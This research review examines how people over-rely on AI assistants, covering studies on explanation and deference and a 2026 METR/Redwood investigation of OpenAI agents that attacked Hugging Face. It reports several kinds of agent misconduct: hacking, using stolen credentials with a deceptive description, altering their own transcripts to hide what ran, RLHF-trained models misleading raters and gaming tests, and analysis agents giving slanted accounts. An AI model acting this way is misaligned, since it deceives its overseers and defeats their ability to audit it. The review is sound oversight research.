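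One of the agent's tools is a second language model that reads the target's activations and answers questions about them. Researchers would train this reader on cases with known answers. For example, they would instruct the target to reply as Harry Potter, record its activations and train the reader to name the character. Barez argues that people can judge from this training how far to trust the reader, since it should be reliable only for the kinds of property it was trained on. The agent then has to translate components into concepts, concepts into medical terms, and those terms into a causal account that lists the strongest influence first. Any of these steps can introduce an error, even if the reader's answers were correct.

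Barez's main measure of success is the share of planted errors that experts catch. Researchers would compare experts who see the explanation with others who see the model's own reasoning, a generic chart of important inputs or no explanation. They would also count how often experts reject correct predictions, because experts could catch every error by doubting everything. A merely persuasive explanation should do badly on this test, even if experts liked it.

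Barez's agenda has no results yet, and one of its examples shows how much depends on the expert. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the target diagnoses a lung infection. The explanation shows that the target ignored the flight. Barez treats jet lag as the more likely diagnosis, but jet lag doesn't make people breathless. A doctor should consider a blood clot in the lungs, which is more likely after a long flight and can be fatal. The target was wrong to ignore the flight, but an expert who corrected it towards jet lag would make it more dangerous. Barez lists the risk that a model corrected by experts will take on their biases and blind spots.

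### Does tailoring help?

Kim and colleagues and Barez both assume that an explanation works better when it suits its reader. The most encouraging experiment is in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), where 628 people recommended exercises with an AI's help. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive one gives the reasons for choosing that answer over the one a person would probably have given. People who saw contrastive explanations became better at doing the task without the AI, and their decisions with it were no less accurate.

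The results suggest that the contrast mattered more than tailoring it to the reader. Buçinca and colleagues predicted *Q* with one model of an average person, and this had only a marginally significant advantage over choosing *Q* at random. Participants in another group gave their own answers first, and those answers served as *Q*, but they learned no more than the group with the predicted *Q*. The study measured only short-term learning. An assistant could use a contrast without modelling its reader, for example by explaining why the chatbot recommends bottled water rather than a refillable flask.

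Adapting a conversation to the individual has worked less well. In He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju's *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 people judged loan applications with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. Some explored explanations of the advice on a dashboard, others through a scripted chat, and others through a version of the chat steered towards the three factors they had said they relied on. The abstract reports better understanding with the chat, but the tests showed no significant difference between the three.

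He and colleagues later added a version in which GPT-4 ran the conversation. People using it spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group, and understood the model significantly less well. They were also more likely to drop a correct judgement when the model disagreed. The researchers measured understanding by how closely the factors people said they had used in their own decisions matched the model's ranking of factors. Someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would therefore score badly, although this group accepted the model's advice 89% of the time.

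Other results depend on when researchers measure understanding. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a flawed model of bicycle rentals, with either a chat assistant or a fixed page of questions and answers, then took the help away before testing them. The chat group answered 50% of questions about the model correctly and identified 34% of its weak spots, compared with 47% and 31% for the other group. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change this much, but a study of this size could easily miss a gain of ten percentage points.

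*SimXAI* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. It replaced the conversational part of TalkToModel, an earlier chat system for explaining predictions, and across 30 sessions people found more correct answers in fewer steps. This shows that a better chat system helps people look things up while they are using it. Kruschel and colleagues measured what people still knew afterwards, which is closer to what a developer needs when the chatbot does something the report didn't cover.

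### Learning and persuasion

Developers could also train an assistant to explain well by rewarding reports that readers approve of, but this could make its mistakes more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of training on questions about long stories and on programming problems. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one of the story settings and from 30% to 48% in programming. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

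These figures need a large correction. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never received the stories. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and restored the text in one of the story settings, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the study with people, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

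The original result therefore provides little evidence about ordinary training, but it is more relevant to an assistant whose raters see only its reports. Like the faulty reward model, these raters can judge whether an explanation sounds plausible but can't compare it with the facts. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on whether their answers were actually correct misled people far less often. Researchers could train an assistant this way using models with implanted behaviours, for which the true answers are known. They could then use Kim and colleagues' prediction test to check whether the assistant's readers had learned anything.

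### What a report should contain

A useful report lets the reader see how far the claim goes and what could overturn it. For the bottled-water chatbot, it might contain the following, with made-up numbers:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot recommends bottled water more often when a hiking question mentions heat. Other topics are untested. |
| Evidence | It did so in 60 of 100 answers to questions with the word "hot", and in 12 of 100 when the word was missing. All 200 answers are attached. |
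| Failed hypotheses | Travel is not the cause: adding a journey without heat gave 11 of 100. |
| Confidence | 90% that heat matters for hiking questions, 50% that it matters for other topics. |

The claim includes its limits because a reader who sees only "heat causes the recommendation" will probably apply it to every topic. Any claim the report makes about feature 4012 needs its own evidence and confidence level, because the investigator may be certain of the behaviour but only guessing at the mechanism.

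The evidence should be something the reader can judge. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts with the help of an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and their trust was more appropriate when they saw only the search results and evidence. White-box results are harder to judge than search results because few people can read a table of activations. A developer will usually learn more from seeing the chatbot's answers with and without the word "hot", and the white-box results can be attached for a specialist.

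An explanation should list the hypotheses that failed and the result that counted against each one. The reader can then see which alternatives the assistant has ruled out, and ask for another test if an obvious one is missing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's top two answers to 122 difficult questions. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, but where it was wrong the gain was only 5 points and not statistically significant. An alternative listed without evidence may therefore do little to help a reader notice that the favoured answer is wrong. An assistant that keeps a full log, such as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent, could take the list from that log.

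If the developer questions the assistant before deciding, the report should also cover the conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, like meeting notes, which the person can check and help revise. The summary should include the developer's questions, because different questions might have led to other experiments.

Jain and colleagues' result is a reason to be careful with the confidence figure, which may only make a report more persuasive. The figure is informative if it matches how often the assistant's past claims were right, so that, for example, about 90% of the claims it gave 90% confidence turned out to be true. The assistant's developers can check this on target models with implanted behaviours, and print the actual success rate beside the assistant's own estimate.

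## When people defer too much

A developer who reads the bottled-water report can accept a false conclusion or reject a true one. Researchers have measured how often people make both mistakes, but nearly always with other tools, such as classifiers, charts and medical chatbots. In the study closest to a model investigation, students tested a shopping chatbot with help from AI agents. No published experiment appears to have measured how often people accept right and wrong findings from an assistant with white-box tools.

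### Trust, reliance and deference

People trust an assistant when they expect it to be right, and rely on it when they use its conclusions to make decisions. A developer may distrust an assistant and still rely on it because the release is tomorrow and nobody has time to check.

Deference means accepting a conclusion without independently checking it. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong conclusion, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one, whether or not the person checked it. A developer who defers to a correct report has therefore made no error, but one who checks a wrong report, misses the flaw and accepts the conclusion has over-relied on it.

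*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Black Box Warning* gives an example in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. A developer would show the same bias if they saw the chatbot recommend bottled water for a ski trip but still accepted the assistant's claim that only hot weather triggers that recommendation.

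People can also rely on one part of a report and not another. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) suggests separating reliance on a model's output from reliance on its explanation. The developer might correctly accept that heat triggers the recommendation but wrongly accept that feature 4012 is the reason.

### When deference beats checking

Suppose an assistant's explanations are right 80% of the time. The developer accepts 95% of the right ones and rejects 30% of the wrong ones. After rejecting a wrong explanation, the developer finds the true one half the time. For every 100 explanations, this gives:

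| | Assistant right (80) | Assistant wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer accepts | 76 (appropriate reliance) | 14 (over-reliance) |
| Developer rejects | 4 (under-reliance) | 6 (appropriate; truth found in 3) |

The pair ends up with 76 + 3 = 79 true explanations. The developer would have had 80 by accepting everything.

In general, let *a* be the assistant's accuracy, *k* the share of right answers the person accepts, *r* the share of wrong answers the person rejects, and *t* the share of those rejections that lead to the truth. Then

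pair's accuracy = *ak* + (1 − *a*)*rt*.

If the developer caught 60% of the wrong explanations instead of 30%, and still corrected half of those caught, the pair would be right 82% of the time. The developer would have to catch 40% for the pair to match the assistant alone. A more accurate assistant is harder to improve on. If the assistant were right 95% of the time and the developer still rejected 5% of its right answers, the pair would be right only 92.75% of the time, even if the developer caught every error and corrected half of them.

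But the number of false explanations the developer believes matters as well as accuracy. With plain deference, the developer would believe 20 false explanations per 100, while the pair in the table accepts only 14. In three more cases, the developer knows the explanation is wrong but has nothing to replace it with. Before a release, that is much better than believing a false explanation.

Studies measure over-reliance in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and people accept 90, including 14 of the wrong ones. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses the share of wrong answers that people accept, which here is 14/20, or 70%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses the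 share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 14/90, or about 16%. Wrong answers that people accept make up 14% of all cases.

Deference is reasonable when a check would take more time than it is likely to save. If an explanation has a 20% chance of being wrong, a check catches 60% of errors, and acting on a false explanation wastes 40 hours of retraining, the check saves 0.2 × 0.6 × 40 = 4.8 hours on average. If only 2% of explanations are wrong, it saves about half an hour. Both figures ignore the time lost when a check rejects a correct explanation. The developer needs a realistic error rate for this calculation, but the measured rates for interpretability assistants come mostly from test problems with known answers, such as implanted behaviours.

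### Explanations people accept and explanations they check

Data scientists can over-trust interpretability tools even when no assistant interprets the results for them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Each had a tool that charted how much every input contributed to the predictions. The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing some high earners' recorded age to 38, which put a spike in the chart at that age.

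The session covered six problems of this kind, and participants noticed 2.5 on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Most spotted that data from 1994 might be out of date and that 20 errors were too few to show how to improve the model. They noticed the four problems inside the data less often, 11 times out of a possible 44. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One who saw the spike at 38 commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

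Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half of them saw charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model, but rated the explanations as no less reasonable and the model as no less ready to deploy. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model highly for readiness. Respondents couldn't run the tools themselves, so the survey shows how people react to finished charts. A developer reading a report would be in the same position.

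Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had used AI systems that were much more accurate than people and would have done better alone. They therefore chose problems on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, and recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test.

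On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve scores further on any task. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, an explanation improved accuracy by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every answer whether they had been right, which would have helped.

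Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a mistake. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, they may accept the answer without checking. The researchers tested this with 731 people across five studies, using mazes with four exits and a simulated AI that picked the right exit 80% of the time. The AI explained its choice by highlighting a path to that exit, and the path went through a wall when the choice was wrong.

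In the first study, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in large ones, which took far more work to solve unaided. In further studies, people over-relied less when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers paid more. People therefore don't always over-rely on AI, and a good explanation can help them avoid it.

The design also gave people a reliable way to catch errors, because every wrong answer came with an illegal move that anyone could see. Words highlighted in a beer review don't show that the AI has misjudged the review, and checking them takes about as long as reading it. An explanation that lets people see when the answer is wrong is probably more useful than one that only supports the answer. This is another reason for the bottled-water report to attach all the chatbot's answers, including those that recommended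 bottled water without mentioning heat.

### When pairs do worse than the better partner

The pair in the worked example beats most people working alone but not the assistant alone. Experiments often find the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 100 experimental studies. They measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

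*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation,

with a correction for small samples. Compared with the better of the person and the AI, pairs scored *g* = −0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would do about as well as someone at the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores.

The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than people alone, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone.

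Most of the systems in that review weren't generative. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), run by the same researchers, uses AI agents to find new studies of generative AI and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. On average, a person and an AI working together did better than the person alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments don't test the AI by itself. The results also vary widely, so neither average predicts how a particular pair will do.

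Pairs in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task tended to do better on both comparisons. AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because explanations that only persuade people to accept a more accurate AI's answers would have the same effect. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory.

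### Experts with language-model assistants

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology with an assistant called CORA. CORA searches medical texts, checks whether it has enough evidence, searches again if it doesn't, and then answers with citations. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers.

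The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they would have done better by accepting every answer CORA gave. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%.

CORA was wrong in 92 cases, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of them. CORA was right in the other 644, but the physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 of those. Given those 67 errors, they would have had to answer correctly in 67 of the 92 cases CORA got wrong (73%) to match the accuracy of always accepting its answer.

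Physicians were more likely to follow CORA's advice, right or wrong, when its citations seemed to support it. When CORA was right and a physician was wrong, the physician switched to the right answer 76.9% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions. Physicians may also be easier to persuade on questions that CORA and its sources get wrong.

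Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

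Explanations may not stop people from deferring to an AI that is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Over-reliance does less damage when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists saw an incorrect prediction in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Twelve of those 120 were counted as cases where adopting the AI's error caused harm. Interpretability assistants are far less accurate than that on all of the tests of hidden behaviour.

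### People who cannot check the answer

Physicians can often answer a question themselves, but Palod and colleagues studied people who could not. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from an AI. Each of the 125 participants judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

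| What people saw | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 56.2% | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 60.4% | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 68% | 47% |

The argument for the answer made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, though the increase was larger for right ones. Only the two-sided explanation clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations increase false trust, but by their own measure, false trust was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%. With 25 people in each group, a gap of six or seven points in accuracy could also be chance.

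Even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If people can't check an answer, giving them some way to test it may matter more than the form of the explanation.

People may not notice when an AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. The 65 students who improved and the 26 who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. Students who noticed the AI's influence apparently couldn't tell whether it had helped them.

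### Students with auditing agents

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes the study that comes closest to a person working with an interpretability assistant. In it, 71 students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI agents. One agent suggested messages to send, one read the finished conversation and flagged possible failures, and one drafted the report. The agents had only black-box tools. The students chose what to send and could change any label or draft.

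Students rarely changed or disagreed with what the agents produced. Of the 160 reports they submitted with help from the drafting agent, 150 were unedited drafts. A second agent flagged 275 conversation turns, and students chose the same category of failure as the agent for 264 of them. One student admitted that with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

These figures measure agreement with the agent, which is over-reliance only where the agent was wrong. Some students said the agent caught safety problems they would have missed, while others complained that it flagged harmless conversations. Most of the students had never tested an AI system for failures before, and 12 minutes is little time to edit a report. A professional who has to sign off on a release might read more carefully, but would also face much longer reports.

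An agent can also help people find errors in another agent's work. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for scientific research that saves a record of every step, along with "audit agents" that answer questions about the record. Scientists working with an audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. The developers ran this test themselves, and it covered scientific papers and code, not the behaviour of a target model.

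### What carries over to model investigations

The finding that people over-rely more when answers are harder to check probably carries over best, because it explains results from several quite different tasks. A developer can test the claim about heat by sending the chatbot a few questions, but testing the claim about feature 4012 takes white-box tools and the knowledge to use them. People are therefore likely to over-rely more on claims about a model's internals than on claims about its behaviour, though nobody has compared the two.

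Developers also get less feedback than the people in most of these experiments. Bansal and colleagues told participants the right answer each time, so they could learn when the AI tended to be wrong. A developer who retrains the chatbot and sees the recommendations stop learns that the retraining worked, but not whether the explanation was true. Early successes may then lead developers to trust the assistant too much, just as the ten correct mammogram suggestions were meant to build participants' trust.

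The physicians had also formed their own answer before they saw CORA's, whereas a developer usually has no other explanation to compare with the assistant's. The developer's position is therefore more like that of the students with the exam problems. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that people who review an agent's research may adopt its framing instead of testing it, so that their review "measures conformity to the agent". It bases this warning on a study of how people respond to AI predictions in general.

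Long reports encourage people to judge whether the work looks sensible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed tasks that an AI agent had done on a computer. When the agent had failed, reviewers judged the result correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a view that focused on the outcome. The researchers hadn't balanced the tasks between the views, so the difference may partly reflect which tasks people saw. But several reviewers said they trusted a result because the steps seemed logical. An interpretability agent can also follow logical steps to a false explanation.

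Experienced people take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes software developers who assume that a coding agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These habits save time and are often good enough. They would be less safe where nobody has time to read the underlying evidence, as when METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had to rely on AI analysts.

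The average loss in Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews is a weaker guide here. Pairs of a person and an AI tend to fall short when the AI is better than the person, but interpretability assistants still miss a lot that people might find. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, for example, the researcher improved on the agent's report, as we would expect from the 2024 review when the person is better than the AI.

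### Ignored warnings and lost skill

Most of this research is about people accepting too much advice, but people also reject good advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", in which people override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Kaur and colleagues saw something similar in two of their 11 data scientists, who made little use of the tool after finding its charts unclear.

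People who have an assistant may also fail to use it well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the group without it. Some physicians may have rejected good answers or never asked the right question.

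Efforts to reduce over-reliance can lower overall accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which interventions that forced people to think before accepting an answer made them reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. In the worked example, a developer who became sceptical enough to catch 60% of errors but accepted only 90% of right answers would lower the pair's total from 79 to 78 (72 + 6).

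People who rely on AI can also lose skill. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented this among endoscopists who use AI during colonoscopies. No comparable study covers interpretability researchers, but someone who only reads reports gets no practice at designing a patching experiment or spotting a bad one. If this lack of practice lowered the share of errors the developer caught from 60% to 30%, the pair's accuracy would drop from 82% back to 79% with no change in the assistant.

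The assistant's false alarms may be the most likely reason a developer would ignore a correct warning. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, an agent that flagged 42 of the 100 with a hidden behaviour and 30% of the 900 clean ones would raise 312 warnings, 270 of them false. A developer who dismissed every warning would be right 87% of the time, but would also release the 42 models that the agent had correctly flagged.

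## An investigation that had to rely on AI analysts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, investigated the incident with a large team of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail how they worked, and lists their dependence on the AI agents that helped them as a limitation. Unlike most participants in the experiments on reliance, who did set tasks with known answers, they were specialists doing real work on questions nobody already knew the answers to.

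### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI asked for the investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The team was due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but returned twice and spent six days there in total. By the end it had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and the team counted about 63,000 messages among the rest.

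Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. In six days, three people reading ten hours a day would have finished three or four transcripts of that length, out of 1,300 in total.

The team gave most of the reading to "analysis agents" that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. One agent often managed a tree of others. OpenAI provided the model for free, and the team estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also raised the agents' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens of text a minute.

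Much of the analysis came from 12 searches of all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked up some of the transcripts and wrote a report. The investigators also read many messages and transcript passages themselves, but an analysis agent had usually chosen the passages. If GPT-5.6 Sol missed something on its first pass, a person was unlikely to see it.

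### Why spot checks were hard

The investigators tried to check the agents' work, but a single message or line of reasoning often made little sense on its own. For example, the word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the data, and the investigators thought it meant a stage in a project until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name.

The reports were also hard to check. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which would take one person about 50 hours to read at three minutes a page. Wijk and colleagues often found the reports hard to understand, and the most important findings were often not prominent. For three of the 12 searches, they didn't have time to read much of the final analysis. They also did some of their writing away from OpenAI's offices, without access to the data. It was unclear from one agent's report whether the agent had confirmed that an experiment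 took place, and they could only note this in a footnote.

They conclude that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice". How much they deferred varied between tasks, because some of the agents' work was much easier to test.

| Work the agents did | How people tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them | OpenAI repeated an early version on a larger sample | Confirmed that the early set of transcripts was far from complete |
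| Estimating when each action happened | Compared estimates with about 139,000 known times | Half were within about 12 seconds; the worst was about nine hours off |
| Writing rules to sort messages by type | Read samples, but not every rule | Not fully confident that the rules worked as intended |
| Finding transcripts that agents had tampered with | Compared the results with cases they already knew | Several known cases were missing |
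| Summarising what an agent did and why | Often couldn't read enough of the transcript to verify it | Unknown |

After the second visit, the matching test suggested that the team had seen only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI ran a larger version of the test, estimated the share at about 30%, and then supplied a fuller set of transcripts. An analysis agent traced 100 random messages from the new set and found the author of 99, though for six it couldn't find the exact action. AI analysis helped show that the evidence was incomplete, and the investigators could act on this because OpenAI could repeat the test.

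The summaries are the weakest part. They support many of the report's anecdotes about what the agents intended, and checking a summary properly could mean reading a transcript as long as several novels.

### Mistakes, slant and possible deception

The team caught some of the agents' mistakes late. For example, one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them.

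A more serious mistake was overlooking that some of the agents under investigation had altered their own transcripts to show one command when a different one had run. An early search for deception missed all of these changes. The team found examples during later analysis and ran a new search, which identified at least 96 affected transcripts, or about 7%. That search missed several cases the team already knew about, so the true share is probably higher. All the alterations the team saw were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

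These examples don't give an error rate, because they include only the mistakes that somebody caught. Wijk and colleagues expect that there are others.

Wijk and colleagues also worry that the analysis agents took on the views of the agents they were studying. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers call its account "substantially misleading".

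A second analysis agent reviewed the episode and was even more lenient. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent in the episode had approval from the other agents and might have believed it had the code owner's approval too. The authors saw no evidence that either analysis agent had deliberately played down the deception. But both ran on the same model, so the second was a poor check on the first.

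A shared slant is harder to correct than scattered mistakes, because reading more reports with the same slant doesn't cancel it out. Wijk and colleagues think the analysis may have been too charitable about deception, and may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. A reader therefore can't simply assume that the agents behaved worse than the report suggests.

The investigators also couldn't rule out that the analysis agents were lying. GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used for the analysis, was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators worried that reading the transcripts might encourage it to side with those agents. They noticed no lying, but weren't confident that they would have. One investigator wrote in a post archived by the newsletter The Code that the team had no strong reason to expect its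 AI analysts to sabotage the work.

That makes sabotage less likely, but the lack of any detected lie is little further evidence against it. The team took some time to notice that a figure was missing much of its data. If an analysis agent had left out data on purpose, the figure would have looked the same, and the team might have taken just as long to notice.

### Would people have done better?

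Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written more useful, better calibrated reports. But they also say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had.

The second claim is easy to accept because three people could have read only a little of the material. The first is plausible but untested. The people who made it had spent days dealing with the agents' mistakes, although they had seen similar problems in earlier work. A human team would also have made mistakes, especially after months of reading.

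Without AI, the investigators would have had to ask narrower questions or take much longer. Three people could have read parts of a few transcripts and reported what instructions the agents in them had received, but they couldn't have estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack or determined how hundreds of them divided the work.

More time did help. After the first visit, the team wrote that it couldn't draw confident conclusions. After the second, it was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. It discovered the altered transcripts and pieced together the order of events in the agents' larger projects only on the third visit. But the team also had more data or faster processing with each visit, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from time alone. Better prompts also improved the agents' work somewhat.

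The team says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Readers can reasonably trust findings that the team tested, such as the approximate timing of events, more than a summary of one agent's motives.

### What the case leaves open

The analysis agents weren't interpretability assistants, because they read transcripts and didn't run experiments on a target model. They also had no access to activations. The investigators couldn't send prompts to the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked its own researchers from using it. Their conclusions about motives therefore rest largely on the reasoning the attacking agents wrote down. The developer of the bottled-water chatbot is better placed, because they can still test the chatbot.

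No second team examined the same data without AI or with a different model, so nobody can tell how many of the problems came from GPT-5.6 Sol and how many came from the deadline or the difficulty of the data.

OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions the investigation would cover, and could redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed the authors to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to OpenAI had more than 100. The authors say OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they mention. They also say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

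On the discussion forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI, but not the investigators, for "extremely restrictive terms for access". The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes. Otherwise, the commenter argued, legislators should consider forcing companies to accept investigations of serious incidents.

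Editorial independence would help readers trust that a company hadn't shaped the report, but it wouldn't make the analysis agents more accurate, as extra time might. METR had already set out what a full investigation should cover, including whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The August investigation didn't cover the causes in training, and three people still couldn't have answered its narrower questions by hand in six days.

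### METR's terms in October

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows the terms in use. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published review, and METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. The August report had carried a similar statement about redactions, so this protection wasn't entirely new.

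Evaluators' access may be changing more. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. This could save outsiders from having to find out what data exist and then ask for them. In the OpenAI investigation, the team received the full message-board data late on the last day of its first visit.

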